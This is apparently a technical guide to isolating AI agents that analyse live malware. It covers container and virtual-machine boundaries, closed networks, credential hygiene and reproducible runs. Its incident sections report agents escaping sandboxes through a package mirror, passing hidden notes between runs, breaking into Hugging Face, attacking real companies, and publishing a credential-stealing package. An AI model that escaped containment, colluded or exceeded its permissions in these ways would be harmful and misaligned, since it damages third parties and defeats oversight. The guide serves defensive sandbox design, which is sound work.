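The researchers tested whether the sandbox recordings helped a separate group of language models tell 80 malicious skills from 60 benign ones. With only the text of each skill, the models caught 54 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the benign ones. With the recordings, they caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding static analysis results raised the number caught to 68, with no extra false alarms.

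However, part of the confinement was only an instruction in the prompt, which told Claude not to use real credentials, send data out, or run unknown code from the internet. A skill is text written to steer an agent, so a successful prompt injection would have removed this part of the protection. The published settings list no memory limit, no dropped capabilities and no network restrictions. The surrounding virtual machine would have contained some of the damage, but the researchers also ran other parts of their analysis on it, so a skill that escaped its container might have reached the results for other skills.

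Claude's caution also changed the evidence, because when it skipped a dangerous command, the recorders captured only that decision. The scoring rules gave a skipped command 85% of the weight of one that ran, provided it appeared in the skill's own files. This seems reasonable for a skill whose instructions openly name an upload address, but it helps less with one that assembles its command only at the last moment. Truong-Le and colleagues also didn't repeat any runs to see how much the results varied.

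### The shared kernel

The host's kernel enforces every setting described so far, and it also handles requests from the processes those settings restrict. A flaw in the kernel can therefore defeat all the settings at once. *Docker security non-events*, a page of Docker's documentation, reports that the default settings blocked more than a dozen kernel flaws, in some cases because the system-call filter refused a call the attacker needed. But the defaults only partly protected against a 2016 flaw that let ordinary programs write to memory the kernel had marked as read-only, and a flaw of that kind can defeat a read-only mount.

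Docker says the list is only a sample of the flaws its developers happened to notice. *ClawLess* (2026), a proposal for confining AI agents, counts 37 published vulnerabilities for standard Docker over ten years, five of them with a severity score above 9 out of 10. Such counts depend on how hard people look, so they are poor evidence of how many flaws remain.

NVIDIA's team recommends giving the sandbox a separate kernel but does not require it. That is defensible for a coding agent, which reads hostile text only occasionally. In malware analysis, every sample may be hostile, and some contain code written to attack kernels. A separate kernel should therefore be required for any agent that has a live malware sample and a command line.

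### Choosing a stronger boundary

| Boundary | What an attacker must defeat | Typical start-up | Windows samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, through any call the filter allows | Under a second | No |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, then the host functions it still uses | Close to a container's | No |
| MicroVM | A small virtual machine monitor, or the host kernel's virtualization code | A fraction of a second | Rarely |
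| Full virtual machine | A larger monitor with many simulated devices, or the same virtualization code | Tens of seconds, less from a saved state | Yes |
| Separate machine | The other machine's network defences, or whatever transfers the results | Minutes to restore the disk | Yes |

gVisor, developed by Google, places a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program, and it answers most of the container's system calls itself. It still needs the host for some things, but it uses far fewer of the host's functions than an ordinary container could. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, *Caging the Agents* (2026) puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20% to 40% for reading files in sequence. Its argument that this hardly matters rests on the fact that an agent spends most of its time waiting for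 the model. That holds for short commands, but less well for a tool that reads a large disk image from beginning to end.

Mogicato and Zermin (2023), in *Design and Implementation of a Collaborative, Lightweight Malware Analysis Sandbox*, built a malware sandbox called SecBox on gVisor and tested it on Linux malware, including the Mirai botnet. They chose containers over virtual machines because a virtual machine needs its own full operating system and malware can detect it by measuring how long operations take. Because gVisor handles every system call, a sandbox can keep a log of the calls outside the container, where the sample can't tamper with it.

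Mogicato and Zermin credit gVisor with the strong isolation of a virtual machine. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) disagrees, arguing that gVisor still relies on the host's operating system, and adds that gVisor doesn't support every system call. A sample that needs an unsupported call may crash, and an agent could mistake that crash for the sample's normal behaviour.

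A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to little more than what a small Linux system needs. The program that runs it, the virtual machine monitor, simulates only a few devices. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, argues that a hostile agent has direct access only to the microVM's own kernel and would have to escape the monitor to reach the host. This argument is slightly incomplete for Linux hosts, where the monitor usually relies on virtualization code inside the host's kernel. That code is much smaller than the whole kernel, but an agent could still attack it to reach the host.

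MicroVMs start quickly enough to use one for each sample. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives a start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor that Amazon uses for its cloud services. Firecracker also provides a direct channel between the microVM and the host, so a harness can send commands and read results without giving the microVM a network connection. Kata Containers, which runs each container in its own lightweight virtual machine, starts more slowly than Docker. Operators can avoid the delay by keeping a pool of machines running, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes. Each machine should still be used for only one sample.

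*ClawLess* objects to hardware-based isolation because it hinders an agent from working with the host and because deploying it takes high privileges that cloud customers often lack. In malware analysis, separation from the host is an advantage. The need for high privileges can be an obstacle, because a rented server is usually a virtual machine and the provider may not allow another one inside it. The builder should check this before choosing a provider.

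Most Windows malware needs a full virtual machine, since Firecracker and similar monitors are designed for Linux. The usual monitor on Linux is QEMU, which can simulate a whole computer with its display, disk controllers and network cards. Each simulated device adds code that a hostile program can send data to. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, an August 2026 report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes an agent that escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. The agent did not escape from Firecracker, but it did crash the host.

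A builder should remove every device that the analysis doesn't need, starting with shared folders and the shared clipboard, which are designed to connect the guest to the host. The builder should also install security updates for the host's kernel and the virtual machine monitor as soon as they are released. Even without an escape, a host crash ends every other analysis on the machine and may destroy records that the harness hasn't saved.

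A separate physical machine shares no kernel or virtual machine monitor with anything valuable. It also defeats malware that looks for signs of virtualization. Recovery is slow, however, because someone has to restore the disk after every sample, and malware that changes the machine's firmware could survive even that. Few laboratories will want this for routine work. It makes most sense for samples that won't run in a virtual machine, or for an agent skilled at finding flaws in virtual machines.

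Container settings still matter inside a virtual machine. In a Linux setup, the virtual machine protects the host, and a well-configured container inside it protects the tools and the original sample from the agent's mistakes.

### A virtual machine inside a container

The virtual machine can also run inside the container. *pokiSEC* (Avina, Hariprasad and Chaudhary, 2025) puts QEMU and its dependencies into a single Docker image, so that an analyst can start a Windows sandbox on any computer with Docker and hardware virtualization. The analyst uploads a prepared Windows disk through a web page. A script then checks the computer's processor type, chooses matching QEMU settings and starts Windows, whose desktop appears in the browser. Stopping the container is supposed to discard everything.

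Windows 11 took about 25 seconds to start on an Apple laptop, but uploading its disk, about 10 gigabytes in the researchers' example, can take much longer. Avina and colleagues suggest reusing prepared disks to save that time. But if the analyst mounts a prepared disk from the host as a writable file, an infection will still be there the next time Windows starts. The paper's rule is to use no host mounts, or only read-only ones. Because Windows constantly writes to its disk, a read-only disk needs a temporary layer to hold the changes.

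To test the reset, the researchers put the EICAR string into Windows, stopped the container and started a new one. EICAR is a harmless piece of text that antivirus programs treat as malware by convention. The string was gone in the new container, which shows that the reset works. The test doesn't measure isolation, because the string contains no code for escaping the container.

QEMU runs at a practical speed only with KVM, the virtualization code in the Linux kernel. Programs reach KVM through a device called /dev/kvm, which Docker normally keeps out of containers but pokiSEC needs. Exposing it lets any process in the container send requests to a part of the host's kernel that an ordinary container can't reach. Malware that broke out of Windows into the container could then try to attack the shared kernel through KVM as well as through the routes open to any container. A flaw in KVM itself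 could let malware bypass the container and go straight from Windows to the host's kernel.

Even so, pokiSEC is safer than running QEMU directly on the host under the analyst's own account, where malware that took over QEMU could read the analyst's files. The builder should pass only /dev/kvm to the container, because privileged mode would expose all the host's other devices too. QEMU can also run without KVM by translating each instruction in software. This keeps /dev/kvm out of the container, but it is too slow to be practical for interactive work, and the slowness makes the sandbox easier for malware to detect.

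The protection that the same image gives depends on the machine it runs on. Avina and colleagues tested it on a Mac and on an Ubuntu server. Docker on a Mac runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so malware that escaped the container would still be inside that virtual machine, whereas on the Ubuntu server it would be on the host. The Mac also ran the ARM version of Windows, which has to translate most Windows malware before running it, so some samples may behave differently on the two machines.

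### Estimating the risk over many runs

Avina and colleagues divide the probability that malware compromises the host into three factors:

Pr[host compromise] = Pr[escape] × Pr[reach | escape] × Pr[persist | escape, reach]

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the probability that malware breaks out of the virtual machine or the container. The second is the probability that it can then affect the host or neighbouring networks, and the third is the probability that it survives when the sandbox is destroyed.

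Each factor depends on different settings. For escape, the researchers weight each exposed component of the virtual machine by its risk and add the weights to get S. The upper limit on the probability of escape is then 1 − exp(−λS), where λ is the rate at which flaws turn up. When λS is small, the limit is close to λS, so halving S roughly halves the limit. Network rules and the absence of valuable files reduce reach. Malware persists only if it writes something outside the disposable layer and a later run picks it up, which is another reason to avoid writable host mounts. The researchers say the formula is a guide to configuration and does not give precise real-world probabilities.

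A small risk per run can become substantial over many runs. Suppose, for illustration, that malware escapes in one run out of 1,000, reaches something on the host in 20% of those cases, and persists in 10% of those. The probability of compromise per run is then 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000. A laboratory that analyses 10,000 samples a year has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.00002)^10,000, or about 18%, of at least one compromise that year.

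The 18% also leaves out a good deal of harm, because the formula counts only malware that persists. Malware that reached the host, copied a password and disappeared would not count as a compromise. Without the third factor, the probability is 0.0002 per run and about 86% over 10,000 runs. That figure is more appropriate for a host that stores credentials.

Both figures assume that the runs are independent, but all 10,000 use the same kernel, monitor and settings. Suppose there is a 2% chance that this setup has a serious flaw, that the flaw would give each run a one in 1,000 chance of a lasting compromise, and that there is no risk without it. The average probability per run is still 0.00002, but the chance of at least one compromise over 10,000 runs falls from 18% to about 2%. If the flaw exists, the laboratory should expect about ten compromised runs.

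Halving the number of runs to 5,000 would cut the risk from 18% to about 10% if the runs were independent. If the risk came from a shared flaw, it would hardly change from 2%, because 5,000 runs would still almost certainly include a sample that exploits the flaw. A thousand clean runs would not prove much about whether such a flaw exists, since those samples may not have tried to exploit it.

The assumption of independence is even weaker for an agent. If it keeps notes between runs, or if many copies of the same model work in the same setup, an approach that succeeds once will probably succeed again. The factors within a single run can also fail together. A kernel flaw that lets malware out of a container may also give it root on the host, so the second factor would be close to 1 instead of 0.2. A second container on the same kernel would share that flaw, so the best protection is a barrier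 that the flaw is unlikely to open, such as a separate machine around the virtual machine.

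## Closing the network and keeping credentials out of the sandbox

The model usually runs on another company's servers, but the sandbox can still run with no network at all. The harness can call the model from outside the sandbox, as it does in CrackMeBench, and send commands in through the container engine or a direct channel to a virtual machine.

Closing the network blocks all egress, meaning traffic leaving the sandbox. Malware often receives commands from a command-and-control (C2) server and sends stolen data back to it, and without a network it can do neither. It also can't infect other machines in the laboratory or join an attack on someone else's website. An agent under test can't look up the answer online, as some agents did in the CTFusion study.

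Closing the network also blocks legitimate lookups, such as the agent's online search for the Gentee archive format when it analysed the fake Chrome installer. An analyst can put reference material in the image instead, or supply it on request. A web search tool on the harness's side is more convenient, but text in the sample could lead the agent to send its findings out in a search query. Some providers also run web searches on their own servers, which sandbox settings don't affect, so the harness has to leave those searches switched off when it calls the model.

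### Giving malware a server to talk to

Much malware does very little unless a server responds to it. Connecting it to the real internet is dangerous and often doesn't help, because attackers tend to take their command-and-control (C2) servers down quickly, which leaves the sample waiting for commands. Analysts can instead simulate the internet inside the closed network.

INetSim, which Crull used, imitates common services such as web, email and domain name servers. FakeNet-NG is similar and can run on the infected Windows machine, where it can record which process made each request. However, malware on the same machine could detect the tool or interfere with it.

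Both programs give standard replies, which are often enough to reveal which addresses a sample contacts and what it sends first. But a C2 server usually expects a particular greeting and answers in its own format. A standard reply can also mislead. The WannaCry worm of 2017 stopped if a certain web address answered, so a simulator that answered every request would have made it look harmless. Running a sample both with and without replies is therefore worthwhile.

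A language model can write a server that uses the malware's own protocol. Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis*, tested this on Mirai, which infects routers, cameras and other connected devices and uses them to flood targets with traffic. Claude Opus 4.5 read Mirai's decompiled code through Ghidra and described its protocol, including the server's address, the greeting, the layout of each message and the number assigned to each attack. It then used this description to write a Python server that lets an analyst order an attack by name.

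The experiment used three virtual machines on a network with no internet connection. One ran Mirai, another ran the stand-in server, and the third served as the target and recorded incoming traffic. When Mirai starts, it checks whether Google's public DNS server answers, then contacts a fixed C2 address. The researchers redirected both connections to the stand-in, so they didn't have to alter the sample.

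The model's description matched Mirai's published source code on all 20 items checked and correctly identified one attack number as unused. Of the ten attacks, seven produced the same traffic as they did under the original server. One only tried to connect, because it depends on how the target responds. The other two, floods aimed at domain name servers and websites, produced no attack traffic because the closed network contained neither kind of server. Hasui and colleagues propose adding both kinds, so a stand-in server would work best together with a simulated internet.

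Mirai's code has been public since 2016, so the model could have remembered it. To test this, the researchers built a variant with a different greeting, encryption key, server address and set of attack numbers, and gave it to Claude Opus 4.7 in a new session. The model recovered all the changed values, but only after the researchers added a function for reading raw bytes from the file. The same seven attacks worked. Hasui and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't depend on memorised knowledge. That is convincing for the changed values, but the variant kept Mirai's overall design, which the model may well know. The method has not been tested on an unfamiliar malware family.

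An analyst with a new sample also has no source code to check the server against. If the model gets one byte of the greeting wrong, the malware may stay silent, just as a harmless program would. The harness should record whether the sample accepted the greeting. If it didn't, the agent shouldn't treat silence as evidence that the sample is harmless. Even a perfect stand-in shows only what the malware can do when ordered, not which orders the real attacker would have sent. If the sample tries to download a second program, the stand-in can't supply it unless the analyst has a copy.

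RIoTMAN, an earlier system, adapts its replies while the malware runs instead of working out the protocol first. Hasui and colleagues report that it got about 79% of 3,024 samples to start attacking or spreading. That is much broader evidence than a test on one family, but they argue that such a system can miss commands and reproduce attacks less faithfully.

Any program that answers the malware has to process hostile messages, so it should run on a disposable machine inside the closed network, with no second connection to the laboratory.

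### The package mirror in the OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal package mirror, a server that fetches packages from public sites and keeps copies. The agents got out through the mirror, which had internet access.

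During training in May, agents started leaving notes for one another on the mirror. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for installing packages, which also let them write these notes. By 26 May, some agents had used the mirror to reach the internet, and in late June others took control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

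On 5 July OpenAI took the mirror offline. It then rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through the rebuilt mirror using a different flaw. The repairs had fixed specific flaws, but the agents could still access a complicated, internet-connected service. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

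According to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the mirror (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to communicate. Running them in separate containers had not isolated them, because all the agents shared one service that could store what they wrote.

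On 9 July an agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine running its container and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls outside that machine blocked the connection, so the agent went through the mirror instead.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR based this on about 1,300 very long transcripts, which it relied heavily on AI agents to read. Both reports say that impossible tasks played a large part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the mirror. Malware analysis can also involve impossible tasks, such as unpacking an archive that no available tool can unpack.

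An ordinary analysis agent is less likely to behave like this. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent, and ran the test without the safeguards its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments, the harness and instructions from OpenAI's commercial coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. But in a malware sandbox, the sample itself could attack the mirror even if the agent never tried.

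OpenAI has since removed the mirror from this environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos argues that such tests belong in an environment completely cut off from the internet. Taken literally, that means a laboratory has to run the model itself, because the harness would need the internet to reach a model on a provider's servers.

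### Every reachable service is part of the sandbox

A list of permitted destinations understates what a sandbox can reach. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service also gains that service's connections. A builder should therefore draw every permitted connection as an arrow, from the sandbox to each service and from each service to whatever it can contact. Anything that a chain of arrows leads to may be within reach. If a chain leads to the internet or to valuable data, the builder has to cut it or protect every service along it as carefully as the sandbox.

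Mirrors, log collectors, result databases, simulated internet servers and other containers all count. An agent run by the security company Quarkslab read a neighbouring container.

For malware analysis, the safest package mirror is none at all. The builder can install the tools in the image before any sample arrives, and build a new image when the agent needs another tool. If the agent has to install software during a run, a local copy of approved packages can supply it without an internet connection. Some laboratories will still need a package proxy, a mirror that fetches packages on demand. GitLab recommends four measures for these:

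- Block every function that a download doesn't need, including administration, configuration and the renewal of access tokens.
- Let the proxy connect only to the package registries it serves.
- Watch for unusual activity. Normal downloads are short and repetitive, so long connections, bulk uploads, repeated requests for missing packages and any use of administrative functions should raise an alert.
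- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as though it were open to the internet.

The proxy should also refuse anything the sandbox tries to store, which would have prevented the simplest form of OpenAI's message board. A shared store is dangerous even if nothing leaves it. At OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's cache with one of their own. The company found no evidence that another run used it, but a tampered decompiler supplied this way could falsify many later analyses.

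### Checking that the network is closed

OpenAI's agents had to find new flaws to reach the internet, but the Claude models described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) already had access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment was connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

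In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the system as real.

In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. This also exposes a weakness in limiting a proxy to official registries. Anyone can publish on many of them, so the proxy should allow downloads only.

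Telling the models they had no internet access didn't restrict them, and it encouraged them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches their developers' intentions). In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A closed network would have prevented the harm whichever explanation is right.

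Agents can also misuse internet access they are given deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet but took unauthorised actions there. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests.

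Anthropic says that checking every internet route beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company's changes include verifying isolation before every evaluation. The harness can do this for a malware sandbox by running a small test program inside it before copying in the sample. The program should try to look up a domain name and to connect to a public address, the host, neighbouring containers and the laboratory's network, over both IPv4 and IPv6. If any attempt succeeds, the harness should stop. The builder should first run the program on a connected machine, because a broken test would also fail to connect.

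The harness should also stop if the sandbox fails to start. With GitLab's sandbox for coding agents, if a job lacks the permissions to create the sandbox, the agent runs without it and the log shows only a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to make the job fail instead. GitLab's sandbox also always permits connections to the host, which may be acceptable for writing software but is a poor choice for analysing live malware.

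### Keeping credentials out

One of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package belonged to a security company that automatically installs new Python packages and scans them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner and sent them to a collection point that Claude had set up. Claude then used the credentials to get further into the company's systems. The scanner did much the same job as a malware sandbox, but it had credentials that the package could read and a network connection to send them through. Removing either would have prevented the theft. A scanner can download a package first, then run it on a machine with no network.

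A malware sandbox should contain no working credentials, but builders tend to leave them in three places. A password copied into an image stays in one of the image's layers even if a later build step deletes it, so every container started from that image receives it. A program normally passes its environment variables, the settings it receives when it starts, to every program it launches, so malware that the agent ran by accident would inherit them. The agent might also print them while investigating an error, which would send them to the model's provider. Mounting the analyst's home folder can expose login keys, cloud settings and browser sessions.

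A rented cloud server may give programs access to credentials even if nobody stored any on it. Many cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address from which programs on the server can request temporary credentials. OpenAI's agents collected such credentials from Hugging Face's machines. The sandbox should have no route to this service, and the server hosting it should have only the cloud permissions it needs.

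The harness can usually do whatever requires a credential. It can log in to the sample repository, download one file and copy only that file into the sandbox. The key for the model also stays with the harness. If a program in the sandbox needs a credential, it should get one that works for a single run, allows only downloads and expires soon afterwards. OpenAI's shared credential, by contrast, gave many separate runs the same access to a service.

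Stolen credentials can also remain usable after the run ends. On 19 July, OpenAI agents based on a different model found material for forging administrator access that earlier agents had left in the mirror's cache, and used it to regain control. After a suspected theft, the builder has to destroy the sandbox, replace the keys, and check any storage the sandbox could write to.

### Data that leaves on purpose

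Closing the sandbox's network doesn't stop the harness from sending the tools' output to the model's provider. Zeltser lists extracted text, indicators such as malicious addresses, and summaries of the analysis among the data sent. This data can include a victim's name from a ransom note or passwords from a stolen document. It can also include the sample itself if the agent prints the whole file as text, because the provider or anyone who reads its logs could rebuild the file from that text.

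The harness can limit how much output each command returns. When output exceeds about 32 kilobytes, the REMnux server switches to a summary and saves the rest in files. This is meant to avoid overloading the model, and it doesn't guarantee confidentiality because the agent can still request those files. A builder who needs a firm limit has to set one for the whole run. The harness can also replace known customer names and passwords before it sends the text, though it will miss any it doesn't recognise.

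Running the model locally keeps all of this in the laboratory. Hasui and colleagues first tried local models, including Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for confidentiality. The models often invented details of the protocol, so the researchers switched to Claude. Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 date from 2024, so it is worth testing a current local model before ruling out local analysis of confidential samples.

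Reports and extracted files also leave the sandbox, and they can be dangerous. A report may contain a link to an attacker's site, or an image that the analyst's viewer downloads automatically, which would reveal to the attacker that someone is studying the sample. A spreadsheet program may treat text from the sample as a formula. An archive can contain file names that make an unpacking program write outside the chosen folder if it doesn't check them.

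When the harness copies out its short list of files, it should limit their size and rename them. It should refuse symbolic links, because one created in the sandbox could point to a private file on the host. Analysts can read reports as plain text, or in a viewer that blocks scripts and remote images. Altering malicious web addresses, for example by replacing "http" with "hxxp", helps keep people from opening them by accident.

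Extracted programs and documents should go into an encrypted archive, with a hash recorded beside it. Encryption mainly prevents accidental opening and stops antivirus software from deleting the evidence, so the password doesn't need to be secret. Anyone examining the contents should unpack them in another sandbox.

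## Giving every run the same starting state

An agent can analyse the same sample twice and reach different conclusions. It may have chosen different commands the second time, or its environment may have changed, such as the version of the decompiler, the memory limit or the files in its working folder. Unless the builder keeps the environment constant, nobody can tell which explanation is right, and a difference between two models' scores may come from the environment rather than the models.

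Such changes are easy to miss. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in late 2025 that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear rule on internet access, and CAISI noticed the difference only by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had published. Microsoft (2026) describes the same problem on a smaller scale, where two colleagues run the same evaluation on their own machines and get different scores.

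### What to fix and record

Keeping a condition the same across runs makes them comparable, and recording it lets someone else repeat a run or work out later why two results differ. The harness should save the details below with each result, outside the sandbox.

| Condition | What to fix or record | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Its digest and processor type | Different tools under the same name |
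| Tools | Version of each, listed inside the container | A newer decompiler recovers code that an older one missed |
| Sample | SHA-256 hash, and the file name the agent sees | Runs on different variants, or a name that reveals the malware family |
| Prompt | Full text, including the descriptions of tools | A small change in wording changes the score |
| Model | Exact identifier, provider, reasoning effort and sampling settings | An update by the provider looks like a change in the sandbox |
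| Processor and memory | Guaranteed amount and upper limit | A decompiler that ran out of memory counts as a failed analysis |
| Time budget | The limit, and whether it includes waiting for the model | A slow day at the provider lowers the score |
| Clock | Date, time and time zone at the start | Malware that acts only after a certain date stays silent |
| Network | Every response that simulated services can give | The sample acts in one run and not in another |

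The prompt and the model's settings can matter as much as the tools. Benkraouda and colleagues compared prompting strategies using the same harness and tools. GPT-5.4 solved 27% of the NYU-CTF challenges when prompted to keep a running list of facts and hypotheses, and 46% when prompted to write down its reasoning before each action. Changing the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, had inconsistent effects. On a subset of the same challenges, raising it lowered the solve rate of Claude Opus from 52% to 45%, while the highest setting raised that of OpenAI's Codex model from 24% to 35%. Chance may explain part of these differences, but a score is hard to interpret without its prompt and settings.

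The clock matters more for malware than for most software because some samples wait for a particular date and others calculate the address of their control server from the current day. A container takes its date from the host, so the same sample may contact a different address when it is run a week later. A virtual machine can start with any date the builder chooses, if the builder also turns off clock synchronisation with the host. Docker gives each new container a random host name unless the builder sets one, which can matter for malware that derives an encryption key or a victim number from the machine's name.

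### An image's name and its digest

Builders usually refer to an image by a name and a tag, such as `python:3.12.7-slim-bookworm`, where the tag is the part after the colon. Red Hat (2025) points out that tags are mutable, so a publisher can move even a tag that looks like a fixed version number to a different image at any time. In an example from Nick Janetakis, who writes about Docker, someone who builds on this Python image today and again in three months will probably get slightly different contents, because the publisher adds security patches in between. He also mentions setuptools, a package that the official image kept installing after Python 3.12 had dropped it. If the publisher later removed it, an analysis script that relied on it would stop working even though the tag had not changed.

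A digest always identifies the same image, because it is computed from the image's contents. Each layer of files in an image has its own SHA-256 hash. A short file called the manifest lists those hashes along with the hash of the image's settings, and the digest is the hash of the manifest. Changing one byte of the decompiler therefore changes the hash of its layer, which changes the manifest and then the digest. Docker says that `docker pull <image-name>@sha256:<digest>` retrieves the exact version of the image.

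A digest sometimes identifies a list of images for different processors, so an ARM laptop and an x86 server can fetch different images with the same digest. Pinning the base image in a build file also doesn't pin what later build steps download. If one of those steps installs the latest version of Ghidra, two builds from the same base can contain different decompilers. It is safer for the laboratory to build the image once, keep its own copy and start every run from the finished image's digest. The copy is needed because a digest can't recover an image that its publisher has deleted.

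A digest covers only the image, not the host's kernel, the container engine, the mounted folders or the start-up options. For a Windows virtual machine, the equivalent is a hash of the prepared disk, plus a hash of the saved memory if runs resume from a snapshot of a running machine.

Pinning an image also preserves its security flaws, so it conflicts with the advice to install updates quickly. The conflict is limited because the most urgent updates are to the host's kernel and the virtual machine monitor, which are outside the image. The builder can install those updates at once and record the new versions, but keep the analysis tools unchanged until a comparison is finished.

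### CrackMeBench's harness

David and Gervais use harmless puzzles called crackmes instead of malware, but a malware sandbox can start and record runs in mostly the same way as their harness. Each crackme requires a password, a serial number or a special file. The twelve that count towards the main score each have 17 to 54 lines of source code.

A script generates the twelve main puzzles from templates. A number called a seed determines the passwords and constants, so anyone with the same seed can rebuild the same puzzles, and a new seed gives new answers. The benchmark also includes eight public crackmes, but David and Gervais report those separately because solutions may be online.

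For each run, the harness starts a container with no network access. The container has the read-only task folder, the writable work folder, and a read-only folder of helper commands, including the one for submitting an answer. None of these folders is inside another, so nothing the agent saves can replace the original program.

The harness then runs a command inside that container to list the installed tools and pastes the list into the prompt. Without the list, a model would have to guess from its training which tools were available, and could waste time calling a missing disassembler or overlook one that was installed. Because the list comes from the running container, it can't go out of date as a hand-written one would. If the builder adds version numbers, the list also serves as the record of tools.

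The model returns one command at a time. Before sending back the output, the harness removes colour codes and shortens long results so they don't fill the context, and it does this for every model. It logs the identifier of the image, a hash of the prompt, the model's name, the time budget, and each command with its duration and output. It also logs when it drops old messages to fit the model's context limit, because an agent may repeat work that it can no longer see.

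To submit an answer, the agent saves it in the work folder and calls the submit command, which only places it in a queue. The harness takes the answer from the queue and runs the oracle outside the container against untouched files, so an agent would gain nothing by altering its own copy of the program to accept any password. The developers also tested the oracle with known correct and incorrect answers.

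The published command for repeating the experiment names the image by its tag, `crackmebench-agent:amd64`, so a later run could use a different image. The logged identifier would reveal the difference.

When a model's provider fails to respond, the harness tries again and logs the attempt. If the error persists, it leaves the run out of the results. This is fair to the model, but it can distort the score if the harness excludes many runs. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding*, a 2026 test of how well Claude Opus 4.6 analyses scrambled programs, excluded two of 22 programs because the infrastructure hung. The model solved eight of the other 20, or 40%. With the missing two included, its score would have been between 36% and 45%.

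A malware sample may itself cause an infrastructure error, for example by crashing the decompiler on purpose. Excluding those runs would remove some of the hardest samples from the score. Before the first run, the builder should write down what counts as an infrastructure error. The builder should then repeat affected runs from a clean start where possible and publish how many remain unresolved.

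### Memory limits and deadlines

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much computing resources affect an agent's score. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting limited each container to the recommended processor time and memory and killed it if it went over, while the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on public leaderboards.

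Under the strict setting, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors, often because memory use briefly exceeded the limit. At three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the runs that had crashed were failing anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points because agents could now solve tasks with methods that needed more memory. In one task, some models began by installing a large collection of statistics packages, which used up the memory before they had written any code. Others did the calculation with Python's built-in functions, which needed far less memory, so the limit determined which approach worked.

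In a second experiment, on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Neither experiment involved malware, so these figures don't show how much memory affects malware analysis. The effect could be large, because decompiling a large program or tracing all its possible paths can take a lot of memory.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container a set amount of memory and killing it only at a higher limit, far enough above that amount that brief peaks don't end a run. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount worked well. Docker's `--memory` option sets only the upper limit, so the harness must guarantee the lower amount by not starting more runs at once than the host has memory for.

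Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted this method in August 2026, running the tasks with generous resources and then choosing settings that didn't affect the scores. It also requires every model to run again if a change affects the agent's environment, its resources or the tasks. If only the checking program changes, regrading the saved answers is enough. A laboratory that stores each submitted report can do the same when it finds a grading mistake.

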